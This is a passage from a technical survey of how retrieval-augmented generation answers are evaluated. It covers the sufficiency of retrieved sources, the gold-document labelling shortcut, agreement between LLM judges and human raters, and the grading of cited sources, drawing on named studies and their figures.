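In constructed tests, the changes can leave clues. In the HotpotQA cases, a distractor usually shares fewer words with the question than the passage it replaced. Software that measured only this overlap ranked 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 76% for Luna. On the IIRC dataset, counting the passages was enough to score 89%. A judge could therefore do well on such tests without working out whether the sources answer the question.

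Chen and colleagues checked some of these clues by matching the sufficient and insufficient sources on them. When the answer's text appeared in both, Luna's score on Musique fell from 0.788 to 0.730. They also built a scorer, RINSE, which combines three signals: whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and how a small model represents the passages when it processes them together. RINSE scored 0.837 overall. Part of its advantage over Luna comes from its graded scores, since Luna's yes-or-no labels tied on 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

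### The gold-document shortcut

Nobody controls what passages real search results contain, so the labels must come from elsewhere. Many datasets list gold documents, which annotators marked as relevant to each question. One shortcut is to treat a question as unanswerable if the retriever found none of them. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule when they tested their scorer on real search results, counting the sources as insufficient if any gold passage was missing.

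The shortcut fails when the answer also appears in a document that nobody marked. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retriever found a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme that reacts with only one form of glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the retriever didn't find that document. Under the shortcut, a model loses credit for answering correctly from the passage and gains credit for abstaining.

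Kochergin and Konovalov measured how often this happens on 858 questions from 211 dialogues. They used four retrievers:

- BM25 with only the latest question. This works badly because people in a conversation often leave out words that the earlier questions supply.
- BM25 with the whole dialogue so far.
- A fusion of three BM25 searches, using queries that a language model had expanded.
- A hybrid of that fusion and dense retrieval.

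Each retriever returned five documents. The main judge, a 14-billion-parameter model called phi-4, read the dialogue, the question, the reference answer and the five documents. It then decided whether the documents supported the core of the reference answer and replied "yes", "partial" or "no".

The table's ranking score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when gold documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Precision is the share of cases labeled "unanswerable" by the shortcut that phi-4 also labeled insufficient, excluding partial cases.

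| Retriever | nDCG@10 | No gold document found | Share of those that phi-4 found sufficient | Precision of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, latest question | 0.18 | 72% | 28% | 0.68 |
| BM25, whole dialogue | 0.44 | 35% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Fusion | 0.55 | 23% | 68% | 0.18 |
| Hybrid | 0.59 | 18% | 72% | 0.10 |

With the weakest retriever, a missing gold document usually means the answer is missing too. A stronger retriever that misses the gold document often retrieves another document that contains the answer. With the fusion, phi-4 rated 133 of the source sets without a gold document as fully supporting the answer, and only 30 as giving no support.

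Some of the fall in precision is unavoidable, because insufficient sources become rare as retrieval improves. But the shortcut also became less informative for reasons other than rarity, as its recall minus its false positive rate fell from 0.52 to 0.15.

Many of the missed answers were in decoys, which are documents that look relevant to a question but that the dataset's builders assumed didn't answer it. With the fusion, the answer came from decoys for the same question in 41% of the cases where phi-4 overruled the shortcut, from gold documents for another question in the dialogue in 19%, from near-copies of the gold document in 14%, and from other parts of the gold page in 13%.

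### Were the judges too lenient?

These results depend on phi-4 correctly judging whether the sources suffice. If it accepts any document on the right topic, strong retrievers may score higher only because they return more such documents. Kochergin and Konovalov tested for this in several ways.

One check, which needs no judge, counts the source sets that contain a nearly word-for-word copy of a gold document under a different ID. Such copies appeared in 1.6% of the supposedly unanswerable cases for the weakest retriever, 16.4% for the fusion and 9.5% for the hybrid. So the shortcut is sometimes wrong, and more often with better retrievers, but copies account for only a small part of the errors that phi-4 reported.

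As a negative control, the researchers also gave the judges documents retrieved for a different dialogue on the same broad subject, which should almost never contain the answer. A second large judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted none of the 858 sets, and phi-4 accepted 4.1%. Correcting for phi-4's mistakes would lower its figure for the hybrid only from 72% to 70%. Four smaller judges accepted between 7% and 31%.

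Claude Opus 5.5 also audited 250 source sets without knowing which retriever had produced them or how the shortcut had labelled them. The table gives the shortcut's precision according to each judge, along with each judge's agreement with the audit and mistakes on the negative control.

| Judge | Precision, weakest retriever | Precision, hybrid | Kappa with the audit | Control sets wrongly accepted |
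|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (14B) | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.0% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 6.8% |
| Granite-3.3 (8B) | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 12.4% |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (audit) | 0.70 | 0.21 | – | – |

The same decline appears with every judge, but estimates of how bad the shortcut is at any given point differ between judges. With the weakest retriever, its precision is 0.36 using one judge and 0.84 using another. Small judges seem good enough to show the direction of a trend, but not to estimate how many questions were unanswerable.

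The kappas are low partly because of the "partial" label. Kappa between phi-4 and Qwen3-14B is 0.44 with all three labels and 0.74 on clear yes-or-no decisions. Kappa between the audit and Qwen3-14B rises from 0.49 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

The audit is weaker evidence than a human audit would be. Two runs of Claude agreed on 97% of the items, but this shows only that the model is self-consistent. A related Claude model had also written the expanded queries for the two best retrievers. All the judges saw the reference answer, so their task was closer to entailment than to the sufficiency test of Joren and colleagues.

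The negative control doesn't rule out that the judges are lenient only towards documents about the same question. To test that, the researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer from the disputed sources. Across three retrievers, it answered 62–67% of the questions correctly when phi-4 had overruled the shortcut, and 23–30% when phi-4 had also judged the sources insufficient. Without documents it answered 1% correctly, mostly because it abstained, as instructed. The gap between the first two results is good evidence that phi-4 was detecting a real difference between the sources. But phi-4 also seems to have rejected some usable sources, since Qwen3-4B answered about a quarter of the questions in the second group correctly.

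A second dataset, MTRAG, has human judgments and no decoys. Its annotators talked to a RAG system and marked the relevant passages. Kochergin and Konovalov repeated their test on 777 of its questions with five retrievers. The shortcut's precision fell from 0.72 with the weakest retriever to 0.50 with the two strongest.

MTRAG also records the passages that annotators saw and rejected. Shown one passage at a time, phi-4 accepted 59% of the gold passages and only 8% of the rejected ones. But most of the disputed answers were in passages that no annotator had seen. With the strongest retriever, phi-4 overruled the shortcut 109 times, and 56 of those verdicts relied entirely on unseen passages, so no human has checked them.

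### How the shortcut changes conclusions about abstention

Kochergin and Konovalov then compared the conclusions a study would reach with the shortcut and with phi-4's labels. Each model had to state whether the question was answerable before answering it. They measured how often a model gave "answerable" a higher probability with sufficient sources than with insufficient ones, where 0.5 is chance. With the hybrid retriever, all three models scored between 0.50 and 0.54 under the shortcut, which would suggest that none could tell the difference. Under phi-4's labels, Qwen3-4B scored 0.72.

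The shortcut also favoured the wrong method of detecting unanswerable questions. Under its labels, the best detector was always a retriever score, which doesn't involve reading the documents for an answer. That is to be expected, because the labels record whether retrieval found the gold document, which the retriever's scores predict well. Under phi-4's labels, Qwen3-4B's judgment was the best detector for every retriever, although its lead was too small to be conclusive for the two strongest retrievers.

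In total, the researchers made 258 comparisons of the kind such studies report. Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them, including 13 that reversed direction. Replacing phi-4 with Qwen3-14B changed 25 and reversed the direction of none. So the choice of judge matters, but much less than the choice between a judge and the shortcut.

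The shortcut is most likely to mislead teams comparing retrievers, because its error rate changes with the retriever. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend using judges from more than one model family and running a negative control on each judge first. If a team has to use the shortcut, they suggest auditing a sample for every retriever and reporting the shortcut's precision on that sample.

### Other ways to avoid reading the sources

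Gold documents are safer evidence that sources suffice than that they don't. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) treats evidence as sufficient when it includes a complete set of the passages that annotators had marked. A document the annotators failed to mark can't make a "sufficient" label wrong. Even so, when Kochergin and Konovalov gave phi-4 the gold documents, it answered "no" for 59 of the 858 questions, and Qwen3-14B did so for 56. Either about 7% of the gold documents don't support the reference answers or the judges missed the support.

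Another shortcut is to search the sources for the text of the answer. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, used a version of this because they wanted to train a model to abstain when memory compression had removed the evidence it needed. A language model stores data about every word it reads, and compression discards some of that data to save memory. They labelled a question answerable if at least 80% of each short answer string had survived compression, including the answers to any intermediate steps, and unanswerable if less than 30% of any string had survived.

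They then had GPT-5 check 400 of these labels, half of each kind, using the shortened text, the question and the reference answer. Excluding the 48 cases it called partial, GPT-5 agreed with 80% of the labels (kappa 0.61). It rejected 55 of the 200 "answerable" labels but only 14 of the 200 "unanswerable" ones.

The researchers read a sample of the disagreements and found that most came from questions with two steps. One question in their data is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and the answer is Mike Medavoy. The shortened text might still contain his name but no longer connect the film to the company, and a text search can't detect that the connection is missing. In the test by Joren and colleagues, the same kind of search mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected sources that did contain enough information. The kind of error the search makes therefore depends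 on the material, so no single correction will fix it.

*TRIO* (2026), a RAG system that trains its own sufficiency judge, gets its labels from results instead. A model answers each question 16 times from the same sources. If all 16 answers are correct, the sources count as sufficient, and if all 16 are wrong, they count as insufficient. But a model would answer "What is the capital of France?" correctly with any sources, so even irrelevant ones would count as sufficient. Chen and colleagues raise a related objection to training answering models to abstain based on such results, arguing that this teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge, not how to judge the sources. On NeoQA's invented news, which a model can't answer questions about from memory, the four methods they tested that rely on a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely better than chance.

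### Partly sufficient sources

Joren and colleagues count sources as insufficient if they cover only part of what a question needs. A study that uses a yes-or-no label must count such partial support as either sufficient or insufficient, and the choice can change its results. With the hybrid retriever, Kochergin and Konovalov found no gold document for 18.4% of questions. If partial support counts as sufficient, phi-4 labeled only 4.9% of all the source sets insufficient, so the shortcut of treating sources without a gold document as insufficient overstates how often sources are insufficient almost fourfold. If partial support counts as insufficient, the shortcut overstates this by at most 30% for any of the four retrievers, and its precision still falls as retrieval improves, but only to 0.28 instead of 0.10.

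The kappa in the GPT-5 check also depends on how partial cases are treated. It is 0.61 when they are excluded, 0.53 when they count as sufficient, and 0.55 when they count as insufficient.

More labels could help, if judges can apply them consistently. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* instead labels each part of a question separately. The test has five three-part questions, each with six versions of the source material that cover different parts. One question asks whether a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the applicant's family is covered. One version of the sources states that the applicant pays and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment entitles them to. A judge that accepts loose inferences could easily conclude that healthcare is free for everyone and call those sources sufficient.

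Labelling by part would work for the headset customer who also asks whether she needs her receipt. It works less well for a question like the one about *UHF*, where the parts are steps towards a single answer. Sources that name the film's distributor but not who founded that company cover half of the reasoning but leave the question unanswered.

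## Comparisons of judges with human raters on correct, hallucinated and abstained answers

An LLM judge can mislabel a response even when the sources are labeled correctly. Researchers measure how often this happens by having people grade some of the same responses. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect on short quiz questions to about two in three on questions about French parliamentary history.

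### Why researchers moved away from string matching

Searching a response for the exact text of the reference answer takes little compute, but it gives very different scores from an LLM judge. When Joren and colleagues graded the same responses both ways, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60.1% by string match and 83.4% by LLM judge on Musique questions with sufficient sources. Their three examples of disagreement, described earlier, show that string matching can wrongly reject or wrongly accept an answer.

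String matching seems to reject correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. Across four models and three datasets, with and without sufficient sources, the judge gave a higher score than string matching in 23 of 24 comparisons. The gap varied too much for a fixed correction. For GPT-4o with sufficient sources, it was 5 points on FreshQA and 19 on Musique. String matching also put GPT-4o 4.5 points ahead of Gemini on those Musique questions, while the judge gave both the same score.

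A judge can also give higher scores because it is lenient. Joren and colleagues prompted theirs to rate each answer "perfect", "acceptable", "incorrect" or "missing", where "acceptable" means that the answer is partially correct or contains the main idea of the reference answer. They report only correct, hallucinated and abstained answers, so they presumably count partly correct answers as correct, and some of Gemini's extra 23 points may come from those answers. They rely on an earlier study for evidence that the judge agrees with people.

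### Quiz questions and fire regulations

Agreement is highest on questions with short, definite answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions each to study how well software can detect a model's uncertainty. The first version has a single answer. The second accepts any item from a list, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is ambiguous because it leaves out something essential, as in "When was that building constructed?" The models answered from memory in one short sentence, and GPT-5 judged the answers. A person graded 50 answers per model for each version. The person and GPT-5 agreed on 98.0% of single-answer questions, 99.3% of list questions and 100% of ambiguous ones.

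These figures, including the 100% agreement, are weak evidence that the judge can recognise an abstention, because the models almost never abstained. On ambiguous questions, the judge only had to decide whether the model had asked for clarification or committed to an answer. Three of the five models never asked, and the other two asked at most 3.5% of the time, so a judge that always chose "answered" would have agreed with the person almost every time. No model declined to answer the other two versions.

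Agreement was lower on questions about regulations. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency and the agency's replies. GPT-4o judged whether a model's answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough compared with the official reply. To check the judge, two of the researchers also graded GPT-4o's own answers. The judge and the researchers both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, so they agreed on 88.3%. The judge rejected 10.8% that the researchers accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected.

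Those shares give a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of about 0.74. The two people had a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so the judge was a less reliable grader than a second person. It failed 15% of the answers that people accepted but passed only 3% of those they rejected, so it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, compared with 72% according to people. The judge was also GPT-4o, so any preference for its own writing was too weak to offset its strictness.

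The researchers' examples suggest why the judge was strict. In one, a person asked whether fire detectors could be left out of any parts of an open-air vehicle ramp. The agency replied that the ramp might fall under an exemption for draughty places such as barns, and advised checking with the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed eight exemptions, including that one. The human raters passed it, but the judge failed it, probably because it went beyond the official reply. There is some justification for failing it, since the list leaves the reader to work out which exemption applies.

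Another question is when a military building needs its first inspection if the date it was approved for use is unknown. The agency said to ask the Ministry of National Defense, while GPT-4o suggested asking the fire authorities. The judge passed GPT-4o's answer, but the human raters failed it. The paper defends the raters' verdict in one place and calls GPT-4o's advice correct in another. Some of the 11.7% of questions on which the judge and the raters disagree may therefore have no clearly right label.

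### Grading against a reference answer or the source documents

An LLM judge can make completely different mistakes depending on what it compares the answer with. In *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026) used a language model to write questions about French politics in 1887 from parliamentary debates and newspapers. A historian graded a RAG system's answers to 50 of the questions and accepted 20. An LLM judge then graded the same answers twice, first by comparing each one with a reference answer from the model that wrote the questions, then by checking whether it was consistent with the documents behind the question.

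| What the judge compared the answer with | Verdicts that matched the historian's | Correct answers failed (of 20) | Incorrect answers passed (of 30) | Accuracy of the RAG system, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 34 of 50 | 10 | 6 | 32% |
| Source documents | 34 of 50 | 0 | 16 | 72% |

The historian put the system's accuracy at 40%. Both methods match the historian equally often, but one makes the system look far worse than the other does.

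The judge may wrongly fail some answers because a question about how a newspaper reacted to a debate can have several good answers, and the reference answer contains only one. With the source documents, it may wrongly pass others because it only has to check for consistency, and an answer can be consistent with the documents while leaving out half of what the question asks. The historian had a separate label for partial answers, which the researchers counted as incorrect, so many of the 16 wrongly passed answers may have been partial, but the paper doesn't break them down.

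With the source documents, the judge accepted all 20 answers that the historian accepted, but also 16 that the historian did not, so only 20 of the 36 answers it called correct were correct. These counts don't support Pellet and colleagues' conclusion that, with a strong enough model, the judge is highly reliable when it calls an answer correct. All of these rates are rough because they come from 50 questions and one historian.

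### Hedged and partial answers

Some disagreement between judges and human raters comes from the grading rules rather than the judge's ability. Suppose the shop's chatbot tells the customer she has "14 or 30 days" to return her headset. Under the single-answer prompt that Goloburda and colleagues used, the reply is incorrect because one of the two periods is wrong. Under the prompt that Joren and colleagues used, a judge could call it "acceptable" because it contains the reference answer. Two human raters could disagree in the same way if they had no rule for such replies.

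"I'm not sure, but it's usually 14 days" is harder still, because it is partly an abstention. In a similar case, where a model asks for clarification but also gives a concrete answer, Goloburda and colleagues count the response as an answer. This seems right for a shop too, since the customer will probably remember the 14 days and forget the doubt.

Almost every study treats partial answers differently. Pellet and colleagues count them as incorrect, Han and colleagues give them half a point, and Joren and colleagues probably count them as correct. Before comparing two studies' accuracy figures, it's worth checking how each scored answers like "14 days" when the customer also asked about her receipt.

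### Grading each part of an answer

*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study by the independent researcher Vahid Mohammadi, avoids this problem by grading each part of a question separately. Across its 30 cases (the five three-part questions from earlier, each with six versions of the source material), the material covers 50 parts and leaves 40 uncovered. A judge reads the material, the question and the response, and gives each part one of six verdicts. In the examples below, the shop's passages give the return period but don't mention receipts.

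| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Covered, and answered only from the material | "You have 14 days." |
| Answer plus claim | Covered and answered, with an unsupported claim added | "You have 14 days, and we pay for shipping." |
| Unnecessary withholding | Covered, but not answered | "The documents do not give a return period." |
| Correct withholding | Not covered, and no claim made | "The documents do not mention receipts." |
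| Unsupported claim | Not covered, but a claim made | "You need your receipt." |
| Refusal | Declined on safety or policy grounds | "I can't help with that." |

Saying nothing about a part of the question that the sources don't cover also counts as correct withholding. A hedge doesn't cancel a claim, so "I don't know, but you usually need a receipt" still counts as an unsupported claim. An added claim counts against the model even if it is true. Refusals have their own verdict because a model that refused everything would otherwise look careful.

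Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, running each five times on every case. The first prompt contained only the reference material and a statement that the model was an advisory assistant. As judged by Haiku itself, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%, and both added one to about a quarter of the covered parts.

Mohammadi then added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to say so when it didn't cover part of the question. Unsupported claims fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which now withheld an answer on 7% of the parts the material did cover, while Haiku never did. The first results therefore show how these models behave without instructions on using the material, and the problem is easy to fix for this kind of question.

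Most of the remaining errors overstated the source material. For example, many job sites prohibit bots according to the material, but a model asked whether bots were allowed answered "No". A model also gave 6.5 as the English score needed, when the material listed it as the requirement for most programmes. These answers are hard to catch because each is close to a sentence in the source, but they can mislead. A student with a score of 6.0, for instance, might give up on a programme that would have accepted it.

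### Three rounds of hand labels

Mohammadi also checked the judge by hand three times. Each round used ten new responses, or 30 parts, which he labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| Round | Rules | Parts on which judge and author agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Haiku judge | No verdict for added claims | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2, Haiku judge | "Answer plus claim" added | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
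| 3, Haiku judge | Clearer rules on what counts as a claim | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge | Same as above | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

In the first round, both disagreements were about answers with an extra claim, which the rules didn't cover. Mohammadi added a verdict for these answers, and agreement dropped sharply. He then told the judge that dropping a qualifier such as "most" counts as a claim, but that a faithful paraphrase doesn't, and neither does advice unless it states a fact.

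The 0.89 measures agreement on an easier task, because the earlier rules let the judge ignore the hardest distinction. The judge didn't get worse between the first two rounds. Any published agreement figure, including the 98–100% on quiz questions, needs similar care because it applies only to the rules and kinds of answers that the researchers tested. The samples here are also small, and the Haiku and Sonnet judges in round 3 differ by only two parts out of 30.

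The author also made mistakes and, by his own account, was clearly wrong more often than the judge. He attributed five of the 12 disagreements in round 2 to his own errors, three to added claims that the judge missed, and four to borderline wording. When he reread the ten disagreements with the Haiku judge in round 3, he found that he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases and that the judge's reading was better in two other cases. The judge had missed three exaggerated answers, and the remaining two cases were borderline.

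### A faithfulness score that penalises abstention

Many teams use a ready-made metric instead of writing their own judge prompt. RAGAS, a popular software library for evaluating RAG systems, includes a "faithfulness" score, which uses a language model to split the response into statements and gives the share of them that the sources support. Mohammadi tested whether this score could identify responses with at least one unsupported claim, using 20 of the hand-labelled responses and counting any score below 1 as a flag. RAGAS matched his labels on 15 of the 20, and his own judge matched them on 19.

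Even the 15 overstates RAGAS's performance. It scored every response below 1, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean, so it did no better than a judge that flags everything. No other cut-off separated the clean responses from the rest. The metric treated advice, arithmetic on figures from the material and "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements.

A shop chatbot's reply of "14 days, but the documents do not say whether you need the receipt" could therefore score lower than "14 days" alone, although it is more helpful. Mohammadi doesn't call this a flaw in RAGAS, since the metric measures whether a response stays within its sources. But a team that chose its chatbot by this score would favor chatbots that don't admit what the documents lack.

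### When a different judge gives a different winner

Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, judge all the responses again. The table gives the share of parts with each result according to the Haiku judge, then according to the Sonnet judge. "Handled correctly" means either a correct answer or correct withholding.

| Model and prompt | Handled correctly | Covered parts with an added claim | Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim |
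|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no instruction | 0.54 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.85 |
| Llama, no instruction | 0.44 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.93 |
| Haiku, with instruction | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| Llama, with instruction | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.06 / 0.09 |

When neither model had the instruction, the Haiku judge found that Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama (95% interval 1 to 19). This lead is fragile because the interval barely excludes zero. The Sonnet judge put Haiku 2 points behind, with an interval from 11 behind to 8 ahead, so its grades don't show which model is better. But the instruction has a large benefit with either judge.

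Most of the change is probably due to the Haiku judge being lenient towards both models, because the Sonnet judge found more added claims in both models' answers. But Haiku's rate rose by 31 points and Llama's by only 15. This difference could come from self-preference, with the Haiku judge overlooking added claims in Haiku's own answers, or from Haiku's added claims being subtler and harder for a weak judge to detect. Separating the two explanations would require hand-labeling enough answers from both models to measure how often the Haiku judge misses similar claims in each.

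Both judges are also Claude models, so they may share blind spots. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats accuracy and the independence of judges' errors as separate parts of reliability. A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The limits Mohammadi lists for the pilot include having no judge from another company, using only two models, and having one person write the cases, the rules and the hand labels.

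### Good judges on one test can be poor on another

Larger comparisons of judges also find that results on one dataset don't carry over well to others. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on two datasets besides MT-Bench. In one of them, JudgeBench, judges have to pick which of two replies is objectively correct rather than which one people preferred, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all three datasets.

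Part of the reshuffling happens because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are close together, between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o, the judge in the fire-safety study, had a kappa of 0.31 on JudgeBench and GPT-5.4 had 0.61, but on MT-Bench they had 0.45 and 0.46. Newer judges seem much better at recognising correct answers, and a test based on people's preferences can hide this.

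These are comparisons between two replies, without sources. The study by Han and colleagues is closer to grading RAG answers, since its judges score one answer at a time against a reference answer. The top-ranked of its 54 judges, Mixtral 8x22B, had an average kappa of 0.81 with the three annotators, about the same as the annotators' 0.80 with each other.

The same Mixtral model came last of the 21 judges on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.27. It most likely did worse there because JudgeBench requires the judge to work out what is correct, whereas a judge with a reference answer only has to compare two texts, which a fairly weak model can do. Mixtral wrote some of the answers that Han and colleagues had it grade, so self-preference could have affected its scores, but Gemma 3 27B, which wrote none of them, had practically the same kappa. A cheap judge may be good enough only for teams that have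 reliable reference answers.

Han and colleagues also show why correlation is a bad way to choose a judge. Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's, so a judge that is always too harsh can still do well on it. In their illustration, a judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45. Of the 36 judges that met the study's correlation threshold of 0.80, nine failed its test of agreement. A harsh judge would give a shop the wrong figure for the share of its chatbot's answers that are correct, even if it ranked the answers perfectly.

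Consistency can also be misleading. When Norman and colleagues reran their judges on the same items, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.99 out of 1 for repeatability, but it was also the judge most biased by the order of the replies. It chose the reply in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often because every pair appeared in both orders. Its verdicts were stable partly because it kept making the same mistake. Repeating a run at low temperature, where the model's choice of words is least random, doesn't fully test stability either. In Mohammadi's early tests at temperature 0, one case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite result in all three runs six days later.

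### Mistakes in the human labels

All of these comparisons assume that the human labels are right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this assumption on four sets of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. By the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but they suspected that people accept a summary if most of it is supported.

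Five open models judged each sentence separately, scoring it 1 if supported and 0 if unsupported, and the scores for each summary were combined by taking either the minimum or the average. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the average is 0.67 and the minimum is 0, which follows the rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported. If human raters apply this rule, their labels should follow the minimum more closely. Their labels followed the average more closely for all five judges on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two.

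Inaccurate judges could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but hardly changes the average. To check for this, the researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand and calculated how many errors a judge could make before the test became unreliable. All five judges were below that limit, although the worst was wrong on up to 29% of sentences in one dataset.

The more direct evidence comes from summaries that people accepted but in which all five judges rejected the same sentence or sentences. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these per dataset.

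| Dataset | Accepted summaries with a sentence that all five judges rejected | Rejected sentences the annotator confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

So a good number of the "faithful" labels are wrong, at least on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. Averaging may not explain all of the wrong labels, because many of the errors in HaluEval's summaries are bits of leaked website text, such as navigation links, which annotators might have ignored on purpose.

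Nobody has repeated this test on RAG answers, but long answers create the same temptation. If a chatbot correctly gives the customer 14 days to return the headset, explains how to pack it and then invents a free return label, a busy annotator may well mark the reply as correct. A strict judge that fails the reply would then score lower on agreement than a lenient one, so choosing judges by their agreement with such labels could favour those that miss small errors. Short answers leave little room for small errors to go unnoticed, which may be another reason why agreement on quiz questions is so high.

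Labelling each sentence or part separately should help, since the annotator judges one claim at a time and can't average over several, but Mohammadi's mistakes on individual parts show that it isn't a complete solution. A team that already has labels can do less work by rereading only the answers that people accepted and several different judges rejected. In the four summary datasets, 61 of the 78 sentences found this way were real errors.

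## Human annotation and planted-text tests of cited sources

A correct answer can cite a passage that doesn't support it, so researchers grade citations separately from correctness. A person or an LLM judge can compare each sentence with the passage it cites. That comparison can't show whether the model used the passage to write the sentence, so researchers have tested this by planting text in the sources.

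### Four lists of sources

A list of source numbers can mean the passages the model cited, those that support its answer, those it relied on, or those it should have used. In each row below, the shop's chatbot received all three passages, including passage 1 (30 days for unopened goods) and passage 2 (14 days for opened headphones).

| Reply, and where it came from | Cited | Supports the answer | Relied on | Should have used |
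|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days [2]", read from passage 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "14 days [2]", from memory | 2 | 2 | none | 2 |
| "14 days [1]", read from passage 2 but with the wrong number | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "30 days [1]", from misreading passage 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 2 |

Only the cited passages appear in the reply. To find the passages that support the reply, a grader has to compare it with every passage and can miss some. In Kochergin and Konovalov's study, a judge named only about half of the near-verbatim copies of gold documents as evidence. To find the passages the model should have used, the grader has to work out the right answer. The passages the model relied on depend on what happened inside it, so they can differ even when two replies are identical, as in the top two rows. The `answer_ids` field in Tripathi and colleagues' prompt mixes the last two columns.

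Citation support is whether a cited passage backs the sentence that cites it. Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on the passage it cites. In the answer from memory, the cited passage backs the sentence, but the model didn't rely on it. In "30 days [1]", the model relied on the cited passage, but the passage doesn't back the sentence. The RAGAS "faithfulness" score measures support, despite its name.

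### People and GPT-4o grade the same citations

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running research exercise in which many teams build systems for the same search tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pays for people to grade the results. In 2024, one task was to answer questions from Bing's search logs using about 114 million web passages, citing passages for each sentence of the answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human grades of these citations with GPT-4o's. The comparison covered 45 submissions and 36 topics, with about 11,000 human judgments.

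The raters read one sentence and one cited passage at a time and chose a label:

- "Full support" means that the passage backs everything in the sentence.
- "Partial support" means that it backs some of the sentence.
- "No support" means that it backs none of it.

GPT-4o labeled the same pairs from the same set of labels, without giving an explanation. Its prompt suggested checking whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence.

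People graded 22 of the topics from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Graded from scratch | Edited GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" according to people | 2,338 (35%) | 1,277 (31%) |
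| "No support" according to GPT-4o | 1,211 (18%) | 790 (19%) |

The 72% probably overstates how often people would reach GPT-4o's verdict on their own. People who have just seen a label such as "partial support" tend to start from it, an effect called anchoring, and have little reason to change it in borderline cases. Thakur and colleagues observe that these raters tended to agree with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake. Easier topics could explain some of the gain, though GPT-4o assigned its three labels in similar proportions on both sets of topics. The 56% is the better estimate of how well GPT-4o matches a person who hasn't seen its answer.

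GPT-4o was also more lenient. On the pairs that people graded from scratch, it chose "no support" about half as often as they did. Its label was higher than the person's on about 31% of pairs and lower on about 13%. The most common disagreement, on 15% of pairs, was GPT-4o choosing "partial support" where the person chose "no support". For example, if the chatbot cites passage 1 for "You can return your opened headset within 14 days", a lenient grader may give it partial credit because the passage says that customers can return goods, while a strict grader would give it none because the passage only covers unopened goods.

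This leniency had less effect on the ranking of the systems. Kendall's tau between the human and GPT-4o rankings was above 0.79. Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.79 means that about nine pairs in ten are in the same order in both rankings.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

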